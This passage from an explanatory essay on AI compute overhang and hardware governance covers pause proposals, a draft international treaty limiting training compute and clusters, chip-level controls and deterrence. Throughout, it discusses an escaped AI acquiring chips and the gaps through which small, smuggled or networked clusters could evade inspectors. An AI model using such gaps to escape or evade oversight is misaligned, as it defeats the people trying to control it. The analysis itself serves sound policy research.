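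Even a developer with no spare chips would probably have a large running overhang, because it could start using its training chips to run the AI the day after training ended. GPT-5's training took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Spread over 100 days, that is 7.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, enough to run about 7,600 copies of an AI that needed 10^15 FLOP/s. Forethought expects that, shortly after AI can do all AI research, there will be enough compute to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Shulman and Sandberg's gradual case works best for an AI that takes no more hardware to create than to run, which is a poor description of current models.

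There is much less room to enlarge the biggest training runs. The five laboratories that Epoch AI tracks used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of the 16 million. If OpenAI had taken over every AI chip in the world, its compute would have grown about ninefold. The room is shrinking, too. Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute, and that their compute quadruples each year while the total triples. They would have about 80% within five years, and after that they could grow only about as fast as the total.

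#### Whether a shortage rules out an overhang

In 2026 AI companies have been short of chips. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reports that H100 rental prices rose about 30% in the months after November 2025, and that Anthropic began restricting use of its models at busy times. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes this shortage as the end of an earlier overhang. Before ChatGPT's release in 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to making AI chips. The world's AI computing capacity has since grown a thousandfold, and demand has caught up.

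In a shortage, the chips are busy, but there may still be many of them. In March 2026 OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, to free computing power for other work. A company with a human-level AI could close most of its products for the same reason, and could also outbid other customers for chips. If one copy of the AI needed 10^15 FLOP/s, it would occupy about one H100, which would cost perhaps $2,000 a month to rent after the price rise, much less than a researcher's salary. The shortage does suggest that nobody could gather a large share of the chips quietly or overnight, which matters more for an escaped AI than for a company reassigning its own chips.

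It is also unclear whether human-level AI has arrived. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from the institute's own work. None met the institute's standard for an employee, though this was only one employer's test. If the software for human-level AI is still missing, the hardware available to run it grows every month. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and at that rate every five years of delay would multiply the number of copies it could run by 243.

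### Building early, slowing hardware or waiting

Somebody convinced by Shulman and Sandberg might try to build human-level AI as soon as possible, before the overhang grows. This assumes that researchers can speed up the software, which Sandberg thought would presumably be very hard, since otherwise somebody would already have done it. It also assumes that people could learn to control the AI during a gradual transition, and that software improvements would not make the transition fast anyway. The table above suggests that the chance to build on truly scarce hardware has probably passed. Building sooner would still mean a smaller overhang, but controlling 16 million copies may not be much easier than controlling 48 million.

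Waiting for better safety methods helps only if those methods improve enough to make up for the growing hardware overhang. If people had a reliable way to control a superintelligence, they would have little reason to fear spare hardware. If the wait produced nothing useful, they would face the same problem with less time to respond. Every capable developer would also have to wait, and the strategy works better if researchers can make progress without more powerful systems to study.

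The remaining choice is to keep hardware scarce by slowing its production. This would make a late but smooth transition possible. Sandberg found such a transition hard to argue for, but his argument depends on hardware improving in the meantime. He listed "perhaps even deliberate slowing of Moore's law" among the possible precautions, then asked who would want to do it. A slowdown that began now would stop the overhang from growing, but the existing chips would remain until they wore out or somebody removed them.

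### Bostrom on faster hardware

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom concluded that faster hardware is on balance undesirable. *Superintelligence 27*, part of the reading group's guide to the book, summarises his reasons. Faster hardware brings machine intelligence sooner, leaving less time to prepare. It also lets developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they have built. It increases the overhang, which gives people less opportunity to respond during the transition and makes it harder to restrict how much hardware an AI can get. Small projects, which Bostrom expected to care less about safety, would have a better chance of reaching machine intelligence first.

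He saw one possible advantage in a large overhang. A very fast transition is more likely to put the world under a single agent, which he called a singleton, and that agent could prevent dangerous competition between rival powers. This is an advantage only if the singleton has good aims.

The conclusion also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom takes an impersonal view, on which the long-run future matters as much as the present. People alive now may die before advanced technology can save them, so someone who cares only about them has more reason to want speed. The guide adds that such a person should become more cautious as soon as society has a modest chance of greatly extending lives, since people would then have more to lose.

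Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in the guide, questions how safe it is to wait. Nobody has seen any sign of alien civilisations spreading through space, so there must be a large obstacle somewhere between a lifeless planet and a visible civilisation. An AI that destroyed its makers and colonised the galaxy would be as visible as they would have been, so AI of that kind probably isn't the obstacle. If the obstacle lies in our future, it is more likely to be some other danger, perhaps one that strikes before AI arrives, and delaying AI would prolong our exposure to it. The argument is speculative, because the obstacle may be one we have already passed, such as the origin of life.

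Amodei also doubts Bostrom's claim that existing hardware is good enough for many applications that help people communicate and deliberate, because people in the 1800s might also have thought they had enough machines.

### Brain emulation or designed AI

Slowing hardware could also change which kind of machine intelligence comes first. One alternative to designing an AI is whole brain emulation, in which a computer runs a detailed copy of a scanned human brain. *Slowing Moore's Law*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, gives estimates of the speed this would need, from 10^18 to 10^43 FLOP/s, depending on how much of the brain's detail matters. A designed AI might need as much, or far less if programmers found methods that evolution had missed.

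Gwern infers that slower hardware would delay brain emulation more than designed AI, because emulation cannot make up for weak hardware with a cleverer design. Slower progress in software and mathematics would delay designed AI more. Slowing hardware as well might postpone both technologies without changing their order.

The inference depends on which estimate is right. A thousand H100s have a combined top speed of about 10^18 FLOP/s. If the lowest estimate is correct, that is already fast enough, so what is still missing is brain scanning and neuroscience, and slowing chip production now would hardly delay emulation. If the estimate of 10^43 FLOP/s is correct, all the AI chips running at the end of 2025 would together be too slow by a factor of about 6 × 10^20. The effect that Gwern describes matters most for the estimates in between, which hardware might reach within a few decades if progress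 continued.

Researchers disagree about whether emulation should come before designed AI. Sandberg suggested speeding up emulation, partly to get an early transition while hardware was still the bottleneck. An emulation might also keep human values. Bostrom replied that human nature is not clearly a desirable template, and that work on emulation could instead produce an AI modelled loosely on the brain, which he thought would probably be bad. A second transition, to designed AI, might also follow emulation. He expected it to be less explosive than going straight to AI and probably easier to control, but was unsure whether going through both transitions would lower the total risk. Gwern does not argue that slowing hardware would be a good idea, and warns that more expensive processors would hurt poorer countries and economic growth. If Sandberg is right about emulation, a hardware slowdown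 severe enough to delay it could close off one of the safer routes.

### Pausing AI while chip production continues

Many proposals for a pause would stop the largest training runs but let factories keep making chips. Critics object that this creates a dangerous overhang, because developers could use several years of accumulated improvements as soon as the pause ended. The next table shows how much effective compute would build up over a three-year pause if the chip stock and software efficiency each tripled every year without interference.

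| What continues during the pause | Growth in hardware | Growth in software efficiency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and software research | 27 times | 27 times | 729 times |
| Chip production only | 27 times | None | 27 times |
| Software research only | None | 27 times | 27 times |
| Neither | None | None | None |

Without a pause, the same 729-fold growth would happen over the same three years. The objection is that a pause would compress this growth into a sudden jump, leaving people no chance to study the systems in between. If neither chips nor software improved during the pause, it would not create this jump, though any overhang that existed beforehand would remain.

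A commenter on the 2023 essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"* estimates a much larger jump of about 32,000 times. He assumes that hardware improves fourfold with each of three new generations of Nvidia cards, that algorithms improve by as much again, and that developers double their spending every year for three years. Multiplying these factors of 64, 64 and 8 gives 32,768. The hardware factor looks far too high, since performance per dollar has lately grown 49% a year, or about 3.3-fold in three years. Using 3.3 for hardware and a threefold yearly gain for software lowers the total to about 700. This is still a big jump, since the commenter says GPT-4 used less than 64 times as much compute as GPT-3.

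The essay itself says that a pause would slow this growth. Chip companies invest because they expect AI developers to buy their products, so a pause would reduce spending on research and new factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Commenters reply that Nvidia also sells graphics cards for games, and that customers would keep using existing models. The second reply has become stronger since 2023. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers, so perhaps half of its demand for chips would survive a ban on new training. Demand would presumably fall further if the pause lasted long enough for customers to lose interest in old models.

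The essay's other reply is that developers could not use all the new hardware at once. They learn to manage very large training runs by working up through smaller ones, because each new scale brings new engineering problems. A laboratory that skipped several steps might lose months to failures. *Cruxes for overhang* leaves open whether growth after a pause would resume at its old rate or catch up with where it would have been without the pause. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year to the time needed to build it. That would slow a laboratory that had to order new data centres after the pause, but not one that could move existing chips from serving customers to training.

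The essay concludes that an overhang leaves safety researchers less time only if developers use it up faster than they would otherwise have passed through the same stages. If the last stages before superintelligence would take a year or two anyway, developers would have to exhaust the overhang in months for researchers to lose time. A pause also gives researchers more time if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived during it. These are good reasons to reject the claim that an overhang makes every pause worse than none, but an overhang could still do harm, particularly if chip production and software research both continue for many years.

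One commenter worries that a pause on large training runs would also push researchers towards new kinds of AI that are harder to understand than language models. If a new kind needed much less compute, the overhang would be even larger.

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause that would address part of the problem. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, for perhaps ten years factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models, but would keep making chips that can only run existing ones. Some of the researchers write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that governments would phase out the old training chips so that nobody could use them in a renewed race.

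This would shrink the training overhang while the hardware for running models kept growing. A vast stock of chips might then be available to run copies of a new AI trained after the pause. The danger would be smaller if most of those chips had one approved model built permanently into their circuits, as proposed for some of them, because they could not run a different AI.

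## Limiting the world's supply of chips

The proposal to phase out training chips in 2026 was meant to change what every developer could buy, not just how one owner runs one machine. The containment argument needs such a measure because its fifth premise is that nobody else gives a similar system more hardware. The idea of enforcing that condition at the chip factory is nearly two decades old.

### Berglas's moratorium

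In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (2008, revised 2012), Berglas proposed making it illegal to build faster processors, because chips are easier to control than programs. He argued that once AI research gets close to its goal, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could finish the job, and that governments cannot stop knowledge from spreading. He thought the missing program might be quite short, since the human genome would fit on an audio CD and, by his rough calculation, only about 0.01 megabytes of it account for the difference in intelligence between people and chimpanzees. But nobody can make a modern processor in a garage, because it requires ultra-pure silicon, a very complex design and extremely precise machinery.

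He worried that it might already be too late. Ordinary PCs could understand speech almost as well as people, and the brain areas that do this make up well over 0.01% of the brain's volume. By that reasoning, 10,000 PCs would have at least as much computing power as a brain, and a supercomputer or a network of hijacked PCs might soon match that. Ideally, governments would also destroy existing processors and return to computers with a 10-megahertz processor and 1 megabyte of memory, about as powerful as a 1990 desktop.

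On Cogliati's ladder, such a computer would fall between the Commodore 64 and the Cray-1. Its memory is only about twice the 512 KiB that Cogliati thinks is provably too little for fluent language, so a single one would probably be safe. But Berglas sets no limit on connecting them. He considers each about a thousandth as powerful as a PC of his time, and estimates that ten million would match a brain if the work could be divided well among them. He claims only that a ban might delay disaster by a few decades or centuries, leaving more time for research on making AI friendly.

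### The comparison with nuclear fuel

Berglas cited the control of bomb-making materials as a precedent. An atomic bomb is relatively easy to make with enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but these materials are very hard to produce, and governments control them. He argued that if somebody invented a safe, cheap car that ran on plutonium, we would not want it on the roads, because the fuel would spread throughout society.

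Nuclear weapons and advanced AI both depend on an ingredient that only a large industrial plant can make. But the amount of plutonium a bomb needs is set mostly by physics, while better software keeps reducing the number of chips a dangerous AI needs. Anyone who has a trained model's file can also copy it, which is impossible with plutonium. Governments controlled bomb materials from the start, but people already own billions of processors.

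In some ways chips are easier to control than nuclear material. Most AI chips stay in use for only a few years, so a ban on new ones would gradually shrink the stock, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years. Manufacturers can also build locks into chips but not into uranium, as Anthony Aguirre points out in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*.

The record of nuclear control is less encouraging than Berglas suggests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, notes that 191 states belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after signing. A nuclear treaty can still make the world safer despite four exceptions, but if one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone,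 as the MIRI team believes, a treaty against superintelligence could not allow any.

### Why chip factories are easy to control

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern argues that governments could control chip production because so few factories can make advanced chips. A factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC planned one for 2015 that would cost more than $26 billion, about as much as the Manhattan Project after adjusting for inflation. Companies dropped out as costs rose. Twenty could make chips with the old 130-nanometre process, but only five could at about 22 nanometres.

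Small accidents at these factories have had large effects. In December 2010, a voltage drop lasting less than a tenth of a second at a Toshiba plant cut the world's flash memory output that quarter by about 7.5%. After floods hit hard-drive factories in Thailand in 2011, one large buyer waited two years for prices to return to their earlier level.

Gwern doubts terrorists could exploit this fragility but thinks states could. A chip factory would be hard to hide because it would need enormous clean rooms, vast amounts of purified water and tens of megawatts of electricity. Illegal drug laboratories, by contrast, stay hidden because their methods are simple and often a century old.

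Most of Gwern's figures date from 2012 or earlier, but production of the most advanced chips is still very concentrated. According to the MIRI team's 2025 survey, TSMC has around 90% of the market for the most advanced processors. Probably only two or three factories run the process used to make most AI chips, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote the draft treaty and published a shorter version in 2026, still rely on this concentration to track new chips. The main exception is China, which is developing its own supply chain and already makes some notable AI chips.

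### How high to set the ceiling

Most later proposals leave ordinary computers alone and restrict large collections of AI chips. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for governments to shut down all large clusters that train AI and cap the computing power anyone may use for training. They would lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms, and would make no exceptions for their own armed forces. He did not say what the cap should be. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, suggests that nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced graphics processors of 2024 without international monitoring. They chose a low number because nobody knows how many would be dangerous.

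Aguirre proposes much higher caps. He would start with 10^27 FLOP for all the computation behind a model's output and 10^20 FLOP/s for the speed at which it runs. Developers would have to report anything above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. The cap on total computation is 15 times the estimate for GPT-5's training, and the cap on speed is roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100s. On Carlsmith's middle estimate, an AI system running at that cap would do as much computation as 100,000 brains.

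Aguirre admits that a cap is unlikely to prevent AGI unless it is quite low. He would discourage AGI mainly by making developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, with the caps as a backstop against superintelligence. But the caps would allow a self-improving AI with the computing power of 100,000 brains, which a hardware limit is supposed to prevent. Caps at this level would stop only the very largest projects, and would protect against superintelligence only if it takes much more computation than most of the brain estimates imply.

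### The MIRI team's agreement

The MIRI team's plan is the most detailed. It sets four rules for training:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- A developer who wants to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must submit the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only techniques on an approved list.
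- Training below 10^22 FLOP needs no permission.

The rule for existing models is stricter because, by mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many are freely available, so governments can't stop people from using them but can try to stop anyone from improving them substantially.

The limit for new models is 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues consider this too low to produce a dangerous AI with 2025 algorithms. However, Forethought estimates that a person uses the same amount of computation to learn, so the limit would not stop somebody who found a method as efficient as the brain's.

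#### The limit of 16 chips

The agreement exempts a cluster from monitoring if it exceeds neither the speed nor the memory of 16 H100s, which is 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and 1,280 gigabytes. A rule that counted only FLOP/s would also exempt clusters that are within the speed limit but have more memory. Machines count as one cluster if they are in the same place, exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second or work together on a job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

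Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s because of how long training would take. Using 8-bit numbers at half their top speed, the chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. But on Carlsmith's middle estimate, they could also run 16 copies of a human-level AI. Although the limit is meant to stop people from creating a superintelligence, one that already existed might run on hardware that no inspector was watching.

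#### Finding and monitoring the chips

Each member state would have 120 days to find every larger cluster, move it to a declared site if necessary and register its location, chips and connections. The state would then update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. They would need permission to move a chip, and a broken chip would stay on the register until officials certified that it had been destroyed. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and a factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

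At declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some recorded jobs to check that the records were accurate. They could also require slow connections between the chips. With 2025 methods, this would hinder training but still let a data centre serve customers. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Judging by the team's schedule, finding the chips in time would be hard. The next table compares that schedule with the time a cluster of each size would take to reach the 10^24 limit.

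| Size of cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When authorities should have registered clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

For most cluster sizes, the authorities would arrive at about the time the cluster could finish an illegal training run. The largest data centres could finish one in an afternoon, so governments would need to start monitoring them before the agreement took effect, as the team recommends. The schedule also contradicts the draft's 120-day deadline, since it allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

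#### Restricting research

The chip limit would soon become too high if algorithms kept improving. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below one H100 in about two and a half years. If it falls by a factor of only 1.35 a year, as may be the case on small machines, this would take about nine years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and think monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

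They would therefore also ban research into better ways of training general AI, training across scattered machines, more advanced chip manufacturing and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Berglas proposed banning chips because governments cannot ban knowledge, but a fixed limit on chips works only until someone finds much better software, so governments would have to restrict knowledge as well.

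Scher and colleagues think a research ban is more practical than it sounds because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Governments could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. These measures might well stop large, open research programmes. The team concedes that a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary hardware would be harder to detect, and such a project could also succeed without breaking the limit on chips.

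AI systems could do some of the forbidden research themselves. When the team wrote the draft, it judged that the models of August 2025 were probably too weak at research for this to matter much. That assumption is weaker now that Anthropic's models write most of the company's code. The agreement allows companies to keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to check what those models were working on, which is harder than checking whether the chips are training a new one.

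#### Lowering the limits

The agreement would create a technical body to test models trained within the limits. If the tests showed that smaller training runs were producing more capable models, the body's head could immediately lower the training thresholds or the permitted cluster size. The change would expire after 30 days unless an executive council, at first just the United States and China, agreed to keep it. Either country could therefore end a reduction after 30 days, even if the tests showed that the old limit was no longer safe.

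### Controls built into chips

Inspectors would have less to do if the chips themselves could block forbidden uses. Many phones already contain hardware that prevents them from running an unapproved operating system. Aguirre describes several similar controls for AI chips:

- A chip could stop working if somebody moved it to an unapproved place.
- It could connect only to chips on a fixed list, so nobody could add it to a larger cluster.
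- It could perform a licensed amount of computation and then stop until a regulator renewed the licence.
- It could produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of compute behind a trained model.

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would combine many of these functions. The design in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) has two main parts. A "guarantee processor" monitors the AI chip and checks that the chip's owner is following the rules, and a secure enclosure protects the hardware from tampering. In the more robust version, the guarantee processor has direct access to the path that data takes to and from the AI chip.

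This system could restrict a chip's location or the total compute used in training, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). It could also require developers to include standard safety tests in any sufficiently large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that an international authority could change the rules remotely. Remote changes would be particularly useful for a limit that had to fall every year, since nobody would need to visit each chip.

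FlexHEG is still mostly a design. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls it "conceptual" and recommends developing simpler licences and fixed lists of connections alongside it. *Mechanisms to Verify* suggests that redesigning AI chips might take three to five years, but engineers could probably place a secure processor beside existing chips sooner. The MIRI team cites an estimate of two to five years for controls that could withstand a state trying to cheat in secret, and in 2025 it knew of no significant progress towards them. In their 2026 version, Scher and colleagues still describe remote checks as early-stage.

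Aguirre is more optimistic and says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. He and the MIRI team may both be right, because the difficulty depends on who is trying to cheat. A lock that stops a company from secretly exceeding its licence might not stop a government whose engineers can take the chip apart.

New controls also don't affect existing chips. The AI chips running at the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 16 million H100s. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that governments would have to manage existing AI chips separately. It suggests that consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt. If Byrnes is right that one gaming card can run an AI as capable as a brilliant scientist, that exemption would leave the most important hardware uncontrolled.

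### Deterrence instead of a shared limit

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on rivalry between states. If one country came close to dominating the others with AI, they could sabotage its project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. The prospect of sabotage would discourage every country from seeking such dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It also recommends tracking AI chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors.

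Deterrence does not require countries to agree on how many chips to allow, but each country has to know what its rivals are doing and guess how much progress they will tolerate. A mistake could start a war over an ordinary data centre. Deterrence works better when dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware, because a large data centre is much easier to target than a few gaming cards in an unknown building.

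The MIRI team's agreement also includes a deterrent. Member countries could respond to a forbidden project with sanctions, then sabotage, and finally military force, even if the country responsible had never joined. As precedents, the team cites Stuxnet, a computer program that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025.

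Gwern draws the opposite lesson from the early Cold War. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme, although that danger was much clearer than the danger from AI is now. Gwern is therefore almost certain that no country will ever use conventional force against chip factories to delay AGI. The examples are consistent with each other if countries attack the programmes of weaker states but not those of great powers. In that case, a threat to attack would be least convincing against the United States and China, which do most of the advanced AI development.

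### Chips that inspectors would miss

Intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents from their size, heat and electricity use. Scher and colleagues are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite hard to find. Sixteen H100s use only about 11 kilowatts, so investigators would have to rely on sales records, informers and undercover operations.

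Smuggled chips are harder still to find, because nobody has a reliable record of where they went. The team thinks smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would make 6,250 clusters at the agreement's limit. One cluster would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but all of them in one data centre would need less than three hours.

The danger from small clusters therefore depends on how well their owners can combine them. Covenant-72B's organisers trained their model over the internet with about half the computation that the 10^24 limit allows. Each participant was expected to supply eight B200 chips, which together have 1,440 gigabytes of memory, only slightly more than the agreement would leave unmonitored. Such a network would count as one cluster under the agreement, but inspectors would have to discover that the machines were working together.

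Scher and colleagues reject the argument that governments could ignore old chips because new ones will soon make up most of the world's computing power. They say that the number of unmonitored chips matters, not their share of the total. If the authorities found 99% of the chips running at the end of 2025, the remaining 1% would still have the computing power of 160,000 H100s. This problem would shrink as the missing chips wore out, provided no new ones replaced them, so the first few years would be the most dangerous.

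### Rivals outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Epoch AI found that open models trail the leading ones by four to ten months. A limit that applied only to the leading laboratories might therefore delay public access to a new capability by less than a year.

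Catching up is easier than leading, so rivals might advance more slowly if the leader stopped. But they would also face less competition for chips and researchers, and the agreement would not stop non-members from continuing unless the members enforced it against them.

The MIRI team would use access to chips to encourage countries to join its plan. Members could own AI chips under supervision, while other countries would normally be unable to buy either the chips or the machines that make them. This could be effective against a country without its own chip industry, but much less so against China, whose participation the plan requires.

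Gwern thought China was very unlikely to agree because its government depends on economic growth, tends to see international agreements as tools of a system stacked against it, and might claim the right to develop as Western countries had. Gwern wrote this around 2012, about a ban that would have protected Western chip companies' lead. The MIRI agreement, by contrast, would give China the same veto as the United States and would stop both countries' AI companies from advancing. Scher and colleagues believe that both governments would agree if their leaders understood the danger. The whole plan depends on that belief, and there is no comparable agreement to test it against.

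### The cost to computing and the concentration of power

Berglas thought people would lose little by returning to the computers of 1990. Word processors, spreadsheets and databases already worked well on them, and he asked whether attractive video games were worth the annihilation of humanity. But people now also depend on fast processors for medical imaging, weather forecasting and much of scientific research, so his version of the ban would do enormous harm even if everyone obeyed it.

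The newer proposals would barely affect personal computers in countries that joined. AI chips are easy to distinguish from phone chips because they have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. But countries that stayed out could lose access to ordinary electronics. The MIRI team's draft also restricts selling them any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better, which would include the processors in most modern phones and laptops.

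Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would also give up the benefits of more capable AI, hurt the technology industry and financial markets, and end America's lead in AI. It could help an authoritarian government by concentrating AI hardware in a few places and having officials track researchers. The draft allows for controls that would let the executive council switch off chips remotely, so whoever operated those controls could disable another country's data centres.

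Supporters of the agreement reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more than the agreement would. If a private company built one and could control it, perhaps one to ten people would have unmatched economic and military power. Governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict exports, and clear legal limits and shared control could reduce the risk of abuse. This is a good answer for somebody who expects superintelligence soon, but a weaker one for somebody who thinks it is many decades away or impossible, because the agreement would create new powers over computing and research to prevent a danger that might never arrive. Supporters also want the limits to last for decades if necessary, which would give any government that wants to abuse them a long time to do so.

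### What governments have adopted

No government had adopted a worldwide ceiling on AI hardware by October 2026. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist. They suggest that the United States and China take steps to build trust, such as voluntarily exchanging information, before negotiating limits.

Existing rules have narrower aims. American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to dozens of countries, but they do not limit how many chips an American company may use at home. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose a systemic risk. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but they may train a model of any size.
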